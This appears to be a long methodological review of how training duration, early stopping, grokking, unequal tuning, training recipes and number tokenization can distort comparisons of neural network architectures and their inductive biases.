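Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained three-layer encoder-decoder transformers on the ambiguous question data with ten seeds, for at most 100 passes through the data with early stopping. The networks learned the task, but their median first-word score on the generalization set was 0.03%, with almost no variation between seeds. No other architecture in the study scored lower, and one of the GRUs had a median of 32.9%. The transformers also followed the linear rule when negating sentences like "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing", putting "not" after the first "will". Petty and Frank concluded that transformers do well on grammar benchmarks because of huge training sets, not because of a helpful bias.

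Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, got a similar result with one-layer transformers, which averaged 7% over ten runs. They also fine-tuned existing 12-layer models, pre-trained on large amounts of text, on the same ambiguous questions. One of these, mT5, averaged 99%. To check whether the pre-training text contained the answer, they searched 118 million sentences from it and found 13 statements next to a matching question. None of these pairs was disambiguating.

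Murty and colleagues then trained decoder-only transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 layers for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds per depth. At intermediate depths, most seeds eventually reached generalization scores above 80%. Murty and colleagues attributed the earlier failures to stopping training too early and to using networks that were too shallow or too deep.

Their text gives the averages only as upper bounds. At the best depth, the average on questions went from under 40% at the point of early stopping to under 90% at the end, and on tense reinflection from under 50% to under 80%. DuSell and Cotterell's figures for the question task, 34% and 92%, don't quite fit the second bound, so all of these numbers are approximate. The first-word scores on English questions compare as follows:

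| Study | Transformer | When scored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty and Frank | Encoder-decoder, 3 layers | Early stopping | 0.03% (median) |
| Mueller and colleagues | Encoder-decoder, 1 layer | Early stopping | 7% (mean) |
| Mueller and colleagues | Encoder-decoder, 12 layers, random start | Best moment in 500 passes | 40% to 50% |
| Murty and colleagues | Decoder-only, best depth | Early stopping | Under 40% (mean) |
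| Murty and colleagues | Decoder-only, best depth | 300,000 steps | Under 90% (mean) |

### How much of the reversal is duration

Murty and colleagues' early and late scores come from the same runs, so only training time can explain the rise of roughly 50 points between them. This is good evidence that early stopping can hide a hierarchical preference.

It is weaker evidence about why the earlier papers found the linear rule. Even at the point of early stopping, Murty and colleagues' networks averaged around a third, while Petty and Frank's were almost all near zero, and extra training cannot explain that gap. Murty and colleagues' networks were decoder-only and had to predict the statement as well as the question, the difference in objective that Ahuja and colleagues examined. They were also four times as wide, mostly deeper, and trained with AdamW instead of plain gradient descent.

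Mueller and colleagues had already found that long training was not enough for the 12-layer models. They started the models from random weights and trained them for up to 500 passes through the data, which is about 390,000 updates if they kept the batch size of 128 from their other experiments. No model's first-word score on English questions rose above 50% at any check, and hardly any whole sentences were right. The models didn't follow the linear rule consistently either. Mueller and colleagues suspected that the models had too many parameters for so little data, while Murty and colleagues would say that they were too deep.

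Murty and colleagues did not train the very deep networks beyond 300,000 steps, so those that failed might have been slower to learn the rule rather than unable to learn it. Their measure of success could also count too many runs, because it includes any run whose score ever crossed 80%, even if the score later fell back. Qin and colleagues' work on total variation shows that some runs fluctuate this way.

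Murty and colleagues also looked for a property inside the networks that would predict which depths generalize. The size of the weights did not predict this, because it grew during training at every depth they plotted. A better predictor was how closely a computation that follows a tree could approximate the network's computation on each sentence. This approximation was closest at the depth that generalized best. All the networks, including those that failed, came to group words in ways close to the correct parse, but those that generalized followed a tree more strictly in their computation.

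### Early stopping on COGS

COGS is a dataset in which a network translates an English sentence such as "The puppy slept" into a logical formula. Its generalization test uses sentences that differ systematically from the training sentences. Kim and Linzen, who created COGS, reported 35% accuracy on this test for a transformer trained with early stopping. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, switched off early stopping in the original code and got 65%. Several further changes, including a fixed learning rate and a different scaling of the word and position signals, raised this to 81%. In their own experiments, in-distribution accuracy was 100% whether generalization accuracy was 62% or 81%, so it could not be used to choose between models.

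The step from 35% to 65% changed only the stopping rule, so it is the clearest result of the three. The early-stopped baseline's score fell to 2.5% when the seed changed from 1 to 2, and it also varied with the type of graphics card. One would expect this if early stopping ended runs while their generalization scores were still rising, because small differences in timing would then produce large differences in score.

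The effect of longer training is unclear on PCFG, a dataset of list operations such as reversing and copying. Csordás and colleagues also credited longer training with gains there. After about 237 passes through the data instead of 25, their transformer scored 65% instead of 50% on longer inputs and 87% instead of 72% on new combinations. But the higher-scoring networks also used the new scaling. With the original scaling, the long runs averaged 47% and 75%, about the same as the short runs. Those runs don't settle the question either, because the original scaling was unstable with the other settings they used.

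### Why loss and accuracy can rise together

A validation set of disambiguating examples would reveal late improvement, but only if the researcher tracks accuracy. The loss on n examples is

−(1/n) Σ log p_i

where p_i is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Accuracy only records whether that answer came first. A network that grows more confident can therefore get more answers right while being penalized heavily for the rest, as in this made-up case with ten examples:

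| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Examples answered correctly | 5, each with p = 0.6 | 7, each with p = 0.99 |
| Examples answered wrongly | 5, each with p = 0.2 | 3, each with p = 0.0001 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Loss | 1.06 | 2.77 |

Csordás and colleagues saw loss and accuracy rise together on the generalization tests of COGS and of CFQ, where a network turns questions into database queries. On CFQ, they separated the test examples that the network got right at some point in training from those it never did. The loss fell on the first group but rose by more on the second. Kim and Linzen had selected their models by loss, which would have stopped such a run too early even with the right validation examples.

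### Grokking and what sets the delay

Murty and colleagues named structural grokking after an effect that Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking*, in networks trained on small, artificially generated datasets. Some networks fitted the training examples but stayed at chance on new ones, then generalized perfectly much later. Networks trained on smaller datasets needed more training to generalize. A typical task is modular addition, where a network sees some of the pairs of numbers below 97 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 97.

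In ordinary grokking, the in-distribution score is poor until the network generalizes, so the researcher can tell that it has not generalized yet. In structural grokking, that score is already near 100% before the change, so the researcher can detect the change only with disambiguating examples.

Recent work has found simple laws for the length of the delay. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, equal to the learning rate η times the decay strength λ. If nothing else acted on the weights, their overall size, or norm, would fall from W₀ to W_c after

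t = ln(W₀ / W_c) / (ηλ)

steps. If the network generalizes when the norm reaches W_c, halving both η and λ makes the wait four times as long. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports delays proportional to 1/η and 1/λ in small transformers trained with AdamW, although the shrinkage was about a quarter as fast as the theory gives for plain gradient descent. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives the same dependence and notes that it breaks down at very low learning rates.

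Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested whether the norm causes the delay. They trained networks on modular addition and, after every step, rescaled the weights to keep the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of W_c. The networks generalized at every norm they tried, but the time needed grew as e^(7.5ρ) for values of ρ near 1. Holding the norm 10% higher therefore roughly doubled the delay, and 15% higher roughly tripled it. Someone who trained the network with the 15% higher norm for only twice the usual time would wrongly conclude that it could not generalize.

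Other evidence limits how far this law extends. The law changed when Truong and colleagues added layer normalization, a standard transformer component that rescales activations. They also list studies in which networks grokked while their weights were growing. Murty and colleagues' networks also generalized while their weights grew, so the norm law may not apply to question formation. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) instead attributes most of the delay to memorization in one part of a transformer, which weakens the training signal that reaches its attention. According to *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), models whose internal features never change show the same scaling with η and λ, so researchers cannot identify the cause of the delay by measuring it.

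Architecture can change how long a network takes to generalize without changing what it eventually learns. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) placed layer normalization at different points in a one-layer transformer and trained it on modular addition with five seeds. Of the four main designs, the one that normalized the input to the feed-forward part generalized fastest and the one without layer normalization generalized slowest, but all four learned the same kind of solution. A fifth design, which normalized only two of the three inputs to attention, had not generalized after 10,000 passes through the training data.

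A network may also contain the rule before its score rises. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) finds that transformers learning to combine facts form the reasoning path early and later extend it to more facts. Similarly, Ahuja and colleagues extracted a hierarchical sub-network when the full network scored only 5%.

### When longer training loses a generalization

Longer training can also remove the behaviour of interest. In-context learning is the use of examples in the input to solve a task, without any change to the weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, gave transformers eight handwritten characters with labels, followed by a ninth character to label. The network could copy the label of a matching character in the input or, because each character kept the same label throughout training, memorize the labels in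 its weights. They tested which it did by randomly reassigning the labels, so that only copying would give the right answer.

Singh, Chan and colleagues trained most of their networks for 50 million steps, in a setup where earlier work had stopped after 500,000, when in-context learning was still increasing. In-context learning peaked, then faded as memorization took over, while the training loss kept falling. Making the network deeper did not prevent the fading, though a penalty on large weights did for as long as they trained, unless the penalty was too strong. They ran only two seeds per setting, but the fading appeared across many model sizes and datasets.

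The training data also affect whether in-context learning lasts. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that it persisted when the examples in the input matched the one to be labelled.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) explains why a general solution might come first and then disappear. In its task, each input contains a few points from a straight-line relationship, and the model must predict another point. The training data use a limited set of relationships, so the lowest possible training loss comes from assuming that every new input uses one of them. A model that does well on new relationships therefore has not reached the lowest training loss.

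One study analysed kernel regression, which predicts from fixed measures of similarity between inputs. As the amount of training data grew, kernel regression learned the average relationship first, then something close to the general solution, and finally the memorized set. The general solution was roughly a simplified version of the memorized one. The study's theory is about kernel methods, but it also predicted that changing the statistics of the training relationships, while keeping their number the same, would delay memorization in transformers.

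A network that has grokked can later lose its generalization. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at about one million steps and fell to about 50% by ten million, though training accuracy stayed perfect. They found a similar collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition. Weight decay reduced the drop in the digit network.

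The transience of in-context learning makes comparisons between architectures harder to interpret. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary 12-layer transformer with one that starts shallow and gains layers, and one that applies the same layers repeatedly. After the same amount of training, the two unusual designs had kept more in-context learning and memorized less than the ordinary one. With only one training length, we can't tell whether they would keep that ability or lose it later.

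### Which moment to judge

Researchers can judge a network once it has converged, at a fixed budget, or by its whole trajectory.

Judging at convergence suits claims about where a learner ends up, and Murty and colleagues' advice to train far beyond the in-distribution plateau supports this approach. But it is hard to tell when a network has converged. In-distribution accuracy settles much too early, and the digit network that collapsed would have looked finished after a million steps. A workable test is to train several times longer and check that the rule stays the same. Even that may not be enough, since Singh, Chan and colleagues needed about 100 times the original length to see in-context learning disappear. The converged result can also reflect the training objective more than the architecture, as it does in Turnbull and Simon's task, where the optimum is memorization.

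A fixed training budget suits engineers, who need the network that works best within the computing time they have. It also suits comparisons with children, who learn grammar from a limited amount of speech rather than from 500 passes over the same 100,000 sentences. The result holds only for that budget, though, and an architecture that learns more slowly will look biased toward whichever rule it learns first.

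The third approach reports the out-of-distribution score throughout training. Singh, Chan and colleagues recommend tracking suitable measures over the course of training, because a gradual loss is easy to miss. Mueller and colleagues did something similar with their pre-trained models, whose scores on new sentences were often unstable. Another of these models, mBART, averaged 59% on questions across its checks but exceeded 90% at its best, so one check could have supported opposite conclusions. A useful summary for an architecture A is

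p_A(t) = the share of seeds that follow the hierarchical rule at step t

which keeps late learners, early learners and relapses apart.

Researchers who track a network's score on disambiguating examples during training may be tempted to report its best score. Choosing the step that way lets those examples influence the result even though the network never trained on them. Csordás and colleagues want datasets to include a separate validation set for generalization, which makes sense for building a better model. In an experiment on inductive bias, however, using such a set to choose the stopping point would supply the evidence that researchers designed the training data to withhold. Reporting the maximum is safe only when it works against the researcher's conclusion, as when Mueller and colleagues showed that their randomly initialized models did poorly even at their best.

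To test whether the choice of moment matters for transformers and recurrent networks on question formation, one could train both with the same objective and many seeds, extend every run well past the last change in rule, and plot p_A(t) for each at several settings of learning rate and weight decay. If one curve stays above the other throughout, all three approaches give the same ranking. If the curves cross, any claim about preference has to include a training length. If both end at the same height after different delays, the architectures share a final preference but reach it at different speeds. Zhao and colleagues trained for 600,000 steps, twice as long as Murty and colleagues, and some of their transformers still followed the linear rule, which suggests that longer training alone will not bring every seed to the same rule.

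## Unequal tuning and training recipes

Researchers seldom choose training length and other settings with equal care for every network in a comparison. Someone who proposes a new architecture may tune it for months, then take the older architecture's score from a published paper or train the older one with default settings. The gap between the two scores then reflects the unequal tuning as well as the difference in architecture.

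The training recipe is how a model is trained, as distinct from its architecture. It includes the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, regularization, training length and data augmentation (altering the training examples, for instance by cropping or recolouring photographs). The tuning budget is the number of hyperparameter settings researchers try for a model before reporting its result.

### The best of k trials

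A common way to tune a model is to pick k settings at random, train a network with each and keep the one with the highest validation score. The highest of k scores tends to rise with k, so the architecture with more trials looks better. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for the effect. If V is the score of one random trial, the expected best of k trials is

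E[best of k] = Σ_v v · [P(V ≤ v)^k − P(V < v)^k]

All k trials score at most v with probability P(V ≤ v)^k, so the bracket is the probability that the best score is exactly v.

Suppose two architectures each have five equally likely scores, depending on their settings. The sensitive one scores 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% or 80%, and the steady one scores 73%, 74%, 75%, 76% or 77%.

| Trials | Expected best, sensitive | Expected best, steady |
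|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 74.0% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| 20 | 79.9% | 77.0% |

If the sensitive architecture got 20 tuning trials and an identical copy got two, their scores would differ by about six points. When the sensitive and steady architectures get the same number of trials, the steady one wins at one or two trials each and the sensitive one wins at five or more.

Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of crossing in practice. To grade the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale, they ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) and a convolutional network. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than about ten trials, and the convolutional network was ahead after that. They also tested an earlier paper's recommendation to keep pre-trained word representations fixed instead of continuing to train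 them, this time measuring the budget in training time. The recommendation held for budgets between about six hours and one day, but continued training was better with ten days, and a simpler kind of representation beat both with less than two hours.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that the formula's estimates are biased and tend to be too low. Suppose a researcher has run 50 trials and wants the expected best of 50. The formula assumes 50 draws with replacement from those scores, and these draws miss the highest score about 36% of the time. The shortfall is larger when the best score is far above the rest, as it may be for an architecture that is hard to tune. The paper also derives an unbiased version.

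The same arithmetic can make an architecture seem to prefer a rule. Suppose that one setting in five leads an architecture to the hierarchical rule. A researcher who tries one setting has a 20% chance of finding a hierarchical network, while one who tries ten and checks each on disambiguating examples has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Tuning on in-distribution examples avoids that problem but may give no guidance. Csordás and colleagues found that weak and strong versions of their transformers did about equally well in distribution. They noticed that the weak baselines mostly used settings copied from machine translation. On the PCFG dataset, their best versions raised accuracy from 50% to 85% on longer inputs and from 72% to 96% on new combinations.

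### Older designs that caught up in language modelling

By 2017, newer recurrent networks had outperformed the LSTM on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text used as a standard test. The measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per word, so lower is better. The newer designs included the recurrent highway network, which passes its state through several layers at each word, and the NAS cell, which an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates.

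Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, gave all three designs the same parameter budgets and the same automatic tuner. The tuner adjusted the learning rate, the weight decay, several kinds of dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and the share of parameters that went to word representations. These are the test perplexities for networks with about 24 million parameters:

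| Design | Published earlier | After tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The published LSTM score dates from 2014, and other groups had since reached 69.0 with a slightly larger network, still behind the newer designs. Tuning improved the LSTM by 20 points and the others by three or four, which put the LSTM first. Melis and colleagues think the designers of the recurrent highway network had already tuned it more than anyone had tuned the LSTM, which they call nearly unavoidable when developing a model. They could not rule out that their own set-up favoured LSTMs.

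Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with new seeds and concluded that a gap of 1.0 in perplexity is robust. By that standard, the LSTM's lead of 1.4 over the NAS cell is robust too. But most settings close to the best one gave perplexities up to 3.0 worse, so slightly careless tuning could have reversed the order. The tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. On a larger collection of text, Wikitext-2, the LSTM led the NAS cell by 3.9 and the highway network by 9.7. On a third collection, where the networks predicted single characters, the LSTM and the highway network tied. Melis and colleagues conclude that the three designs have similar capacities and differ mainly in how easily they train and how well regularization works on them. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reached a similar conclusion, with a plain LSTM that scored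 57.3 on Penn Treebank.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on transformers. They reimplemented more than 40 published modifications in one codebase and compared each with an ordinary encoder-decoder transformer of 223 million parameters, nearly always using the same hyperparameters. Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mainly small changes such as a different activation function (the nonlinear step inside a layer), changes that added parameters or slowed the network down, or ideas developed in the same codebase. To check for mistakes, they wrote to the creators of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed the implementation was correct.

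Their shared recipe favored the baseline, though, because it came from T5, an earlier transformer of almost the same design. To see how much this mattered, they tuned the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly and had done worse than the baseline. Only two of the 25 configurations they tried beat the original settings. The best one lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, which closed more than half of the gap to the baseline's 2.182 after the same amount of training.

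Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 modifications, nearly all of them newer, in a decoder-only model with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained every model with the same recipe, without tuning it for individual methods, and scored each by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Three runs of the baseline averaged 48.3% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance of at least one false positive, so they also applied a stricter threshold. Two modifications beat the baseline by that standard. Softpick, which sets weak attention weights to zero, gained 0.9 points. The other, which changes where the network normalizes its activations, gained 0.7 points but failed to train with any of the three seeds at 3 billion parameters.

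The title is slightly stronger than the results support. Zhao, Lu and colleagues also trained seven promising modifications at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Six of them had missed the strict threshold at the smaller size. The baseline was run only once at 3 billion parameters, so an unlucky run could account for part of each gain. Still, the conclusion that "most modifications do not transfer" depends partly on how strict the threshold is.

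### Retraining convolutional networks

In image recognition, researchers spent several years asking how much of the vision transformer's advantage came from its training recipe. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them like words in a sentence. The older standard was the ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers. ResNet-50 has 50 layers. The usual measure is accuracy on ImageNet.

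Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, improved ResNet-50's training recipe without changing its architecture. They used a newer optimizer, a different loss and stronger augmentation, including blending two photographs into one training image. After 600 passes through the data, accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 76.1% for the standard published weights. Longer training doesn't explain the whole gain, because a version with only 100 passes and smaller training images reached 78.1%. They also trained ResNet-50 with 100 seeds on their 300-pass recipe, and the scores ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, a spread several times smaller than the gain from changing the recipe.

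In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) raised the accuracy of a 200-layer ResNet from 79.0% to 82.2% with training methods alone, and to 83.4% by adding two small changes to the architecture. They added the methods one at a time, and the order mattered. Increasing training from 90 to 350 passes over the data lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, because the network overfitted until they added more regularization. Dropout lowered it by 0.3 points, and then a smaller weight decay raised it by 1.5. Someone who tested either longer training or dropout alone would have rejected it, although both were part of the best recipe.

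Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, measured how much of the gap came from the recipe and how much from the architecture. They first trained ResNet-50 with a recipe similar to those used for recent vision transformers, which raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. Then they kept the recipe fixed and changed the architecture step by step to resemble the Swin transformer, a vision transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image. They enlarged the convolutional filters, removed some activation functions and normalization layers, and redistributed computation between stages, but never added attention. The network reached 81.4%, slightly above the Swin transformer of the same size. They called the finished design ConvNeXt.

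The recipe and the redesign up to that point therefore contributed about the same amount, 2.7 and 2.6 points. The 0.1-point lead over the Swin transformer means little, because Liu and colleagues chose their design changes by ImageNet accuracy. Each change they tried was a kind of tuning trial, and the Swin transformer got none in this comparison.

At larger scale, the dispute was about how much compute each architecture needs. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reported that it needed two to four times less compute than ResNets to reach the same accuracy after pre-training on a very large set of labelled images. Smith, Brock and colleagues objected in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) that such comparisons used weak convolutional baselines. They pre-trained NFNets, a newer convolutional family, on about 4 billion images and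 tuned the learning rate separately for each training length. The largest NFNet reached 90.3% on ImageNet after 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, and 90.4% with one more form of augmentation. They estimate that two vision transformers with 90.2% and 90.3% accuracy would need 120,000 and 130,000 core hours on the same chips.

### Robustness and texture

Several papers had reported that transformers cope better than convolutional networks with altered or unusual images. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) pointed out that those papers compared networks that differed in size and training recipe, for example a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters and a transformer with 86 million. They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, after training both to about 77% accuracy on ImageNet.

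In a test where an attacker pastes small textured patches onto images, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-S had been trained with strong augmentation and ResNet-50 without it. When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with two of the transformer's three augmentation methods, it scored 52.4%, so the difference in training recipes explained the whole gap in this test.

A second test used images with tiny changes to the pixels, after both networks had trained on such images. ResNet-50 scored 32.3% and DeiT-S 40.3%. With the transformer's activation function, ResNet-50 also scored 40.3%. The activation function is part of the network, though Bai and colleagues count it as part of the transformer's training recipe, so this result shows that a small change of architecture can remove the gap.

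The transformer was still better on out-of-distribution images, by 9.0 points on difficult natural photographs and 4.7 points on stylized images, which keep an object's overall shape but lose its local texture. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the transformer's attention-based design, because changes to the recipe had only small effects.

Two of them soon argued against that explanation. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained every network with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe and redesigned the ResNet without adding attention. Their version cuts the image into patches, uses larger filters and has fewer activation and normalization layers.

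| Test | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | Redesigned ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized images, accuracy | 9.9% | 16.2% | 18.6% |
| Artistic renditions, accuracy | 39.2% | 41.9% | 45.9% |
| Sketches, accuracy | 27.7% | 29.1% | 33.0% |
| Corrupted images, error (lower is better) | 51.2% | 42.8% | 42.3% |

Since the recipe was the same throughout, the architecture produced the differences in this table, but attention was not necessary for them. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) compared ConvNeXt with the best transformers of the time. They found no clear winner, and that both families relied too much on texture and background.

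Texture bias, or reliance on texture, is the closest parallel in vision to the choice between the linear and hierarchical rules. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate a cat, so the training data are ambiguous and a classifier can rely on either. An image with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin is a disambiguating example. Katherine Hermann and colleagues reported in 2020 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly followed texture, and that augmentation affected this preference more than architecture did. With milder cropping and some added colour distortion, noise and blur, the networks mostly followed shape.

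Architecture can matter too. With the training recipe fixed, one of Wang and colleagues' designs improved from 10.6% to 17.0% accuracy on stylized images when its input was split into 16-pixel patches. But that test measures how well a network classifies images without relying on texture, not which cue it follows when shape and texture conflict, so the result doesn't contradict Hermann and colleagues.

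### What "equal" can mean

Wightman and colleagues write a model's accuracy as f(A, T, N), where A is the architecture, T the training recipe and N the measurement noise. A fair comparison of two architectures, A₁ and A₂, needs a rule for choosing T, and there are at least four candidates.

The first is to use the same settings for both. Wightman and colleagues built separate recipes for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S and trained each network with both. They also tried the transformer with shorter and longer versions of the ResNet recipe. These are the ImageNet accuracies:

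| Recipe | Passes | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built for ResNet-50, smaller training images | 100 | 78.1% | 73.8% |
| Built for ResNet-50 | 300 | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| Built for ResNet-50 | 600 | 80.4% | 80.6% |
| Built for DeiT-S | 300 | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Within each row, both networks use the same settings, but the gap ranges from 4.3 points in favour of ResNet-50 to 1.2 points in favour of DeiT-S. The gaps in the middle two rows are too small to trust. The ResNet-50 score of 79.9% comes from a seed that scored 0.13 points above the average of the 100 seeds, which accounts for almost half of its lead in that row. On a separate set of test photographs, DeiT-S did better with both 300-pass recipes, though by only 0.2 points with the ResNet recipe.

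Researchers can also give each architecture the same number of trials, as DuSell and Cotterell did for their grammar experiments. The invented numbers above show that the winner can depend on how many trials each gets. It can also depend on the range of settings searched, because a range that suits one architecture may contain few good settings for another.

Giving each architecture the same amount of compute accounts for the fact that some need more of it to train. If each run of the sensitive architecture takes five times as much compute as a run of the steady one, the budget for five steady trials covers one sensitive trial. The steady architecture then wins by 76.6% to 70.0%, although it loses when both get five trials. The compute needed also depends on the hardware. On TPU-v4 chips, Smith and colleagues' NFNet, a convolutional network, took less compute than the two comparable transformers.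 On the older TPU-v3 chips, they estimate that it would need about 250,000 core hours (the paper prints "250", evidently in thousands), while the transformers took 210,000 and 230,000.

The fourth option is to compare architectures using the best training recipe for each, T*(A). The best 300-pass results in the table are 79.9% for ResNet-50 and 80.4% for DeiT-S, so the transformer is more accurate under this definition. The definition suits claims about what an architecture can achieve, but nobody can confirm that they have found T*(A). Wightman and colleagues call the full search unrealistic, and they improved ResNet-50 by 4.3 points six years after its publication, even though it was one of the most heavily studied networks in the field.

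### Whether a shared recipe handicaps the newcomer

Critics of controlled comparisons say that a recipe developed for one architecture handicaps the other, and Bai and colleagues' results support this. When they trained DeiT-S on adversarial images with a ResNet recipe, its accuracy fell by 6.6 points on clean images and by 8.4 points under attack. ResNet-50 failed to train with the transformer's optimizer. Even with its own usual augmentation, DeiT-S scored only about 4% under attack, because the images became too hard to learn from. It scored about 44% when Bai and colleagues introduced the augmentation gradually, so a study that stopped at the first failure would have wrongly reported that transformers can't learn this task.

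Narang and colleagues reply that a useful modification should work without special tuning, and that if tuning were the problem, some of the many modifications would have suited the shared settings by chance. Zhao, Lu and colleagues argue that tuning each method separately would bring back the confound they had removed, because some methods would get more effort than others. They accept that a shared recipe puts a method with its own recommended recipe at a disadvantage, and that a different recipe might have worked for the designs that failed to train. ConvNeXt is also evidence against a large disadvantage from a shared recipe, because it matched the Swin transformer under a recipe designed for transformers, though its designers chose its features while using that recipe.

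These replies suit an engineer deciding whether to add a modification to an existing system. They are weaker for claims about inductive bias, which concern what the architecture itself contributes. For those claims, the most informative design trains each architecture with both recipes, as in the two 300-pass rows of the table. DeiT-S led by 0.45 points on average over those two recipes, but switching recipes changed the gap by 1.5 points. The interaction between architecture and recipe was therefore larger than the average effect of architecture, so a single number for the effect of architecture would have been misleading. In question formation, one could tune one recipe for an LSTM and another for a transformer, then train both networks with each. If neither network's rule changed with the recipe, unequal tuning would no longer be a plausible explanation for the difference between them.

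Recent work on new architectures still runs into this problem. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks learn a function on each connection, while an ordinary network learns only a weight, and researchers disagree about whether they outperform multilayer perceptrons. Jaraiz, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction*, trained them on 39 simulations to predict the air pressure over a wing section. The Kolmogorov-Arnold network did slightly worse than a well-trained perceptron, and its performance depended heavily on hyperparameters and even on the seed. It needed far fewer parameters than the tuned perceptron, but perceptrons of similar or smaller size did about as well.

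For language models, the 2026 evidence is strongest for changes within the transformer. Zhao, Lu and colleagues deliberately excluded state-space models, which carry a running summary through the text much as recurrent networks do, and models with linear attention, which approximates ordinary attention with less computation. Their results therefore don't show whether the gaps between these models and transformers would remain under a shared recipe.

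## Tokenization, number format and position encoding

Two groups can train the same architecture with the same recipe but represent the input differently. The difference matters most for length generalization. A transformer that adds five-digit numbers perfectly often gets six-digit sums wrong. Some of these failures, which researchers have taken as evidence about the architecture, disappear when the digit order, the tokenization of numbers or the position encoding changes.

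### How tokenizers cut numbers

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. As a result, OpenAI's GPT-3 tokenizer has single tokens for some three-digit numbers but not others. Some later tokenizers split numbers by fixed rules. Google's PaLM and Meta's first Llama models use one token per digit. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every number of up to three digits, and they split longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left.

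Cutting from the left can shift the columns of a sum. Here is 6048217 + 5370945 = 11419162 with both cuts:

| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 604, 821, 7 | 6, 048, 217 |
| Second number | 537, 094, 5 | 5, 370, 945 |
| Sum | 114, 191, 62 | 11, 419, 162 |

With the right-hand cut, a model can add token by token: 217 + 945 gives 162 and a carry, 048 + 370 plus the carry gives 419, and 6 + 5 gives 11. With the left-hand cut, the token 191 in the sum comes from 482 + 709, neither of which is a token, so the model has to combine the last digit of each number's first token with the first two digits of its second. The columns shift because the sum has one more digit than the numbers being added. If the sum had seven digits, the left-hand cut would line up too.

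Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, measured how the direction of digit grouping affects addition in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They couldn't change the tokenizer, so they put a comma between every three digits, counting from the right, which forces the tokenizer to group digits the same way. The test had 90 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, and each prompt included eight solved examples. Commas raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 from 75.6% to 97.8% and that of GPT-4 from 84.4% to 98.9%.

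Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash marks worked about as well as commas in the same places, so commas probably did not help just because they are common in written numbers. The extra tokens, which give the model more steps of computation, probably do not explain the gain either, because separators that kept the digits grouped from the left did not help, and neither did extra spaces around the plus and equals signs.

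The errors also followed the token boundaries. In a larger test of 1,300 sums, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with both cuts when the answer was as long as one of the two numbers. When the answer was longer, GPT-3.5 got 8.25% of the sums right with the left-hand cut. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference, but a researcher who saw only the overall score might conclude that the model was bad at carrying.

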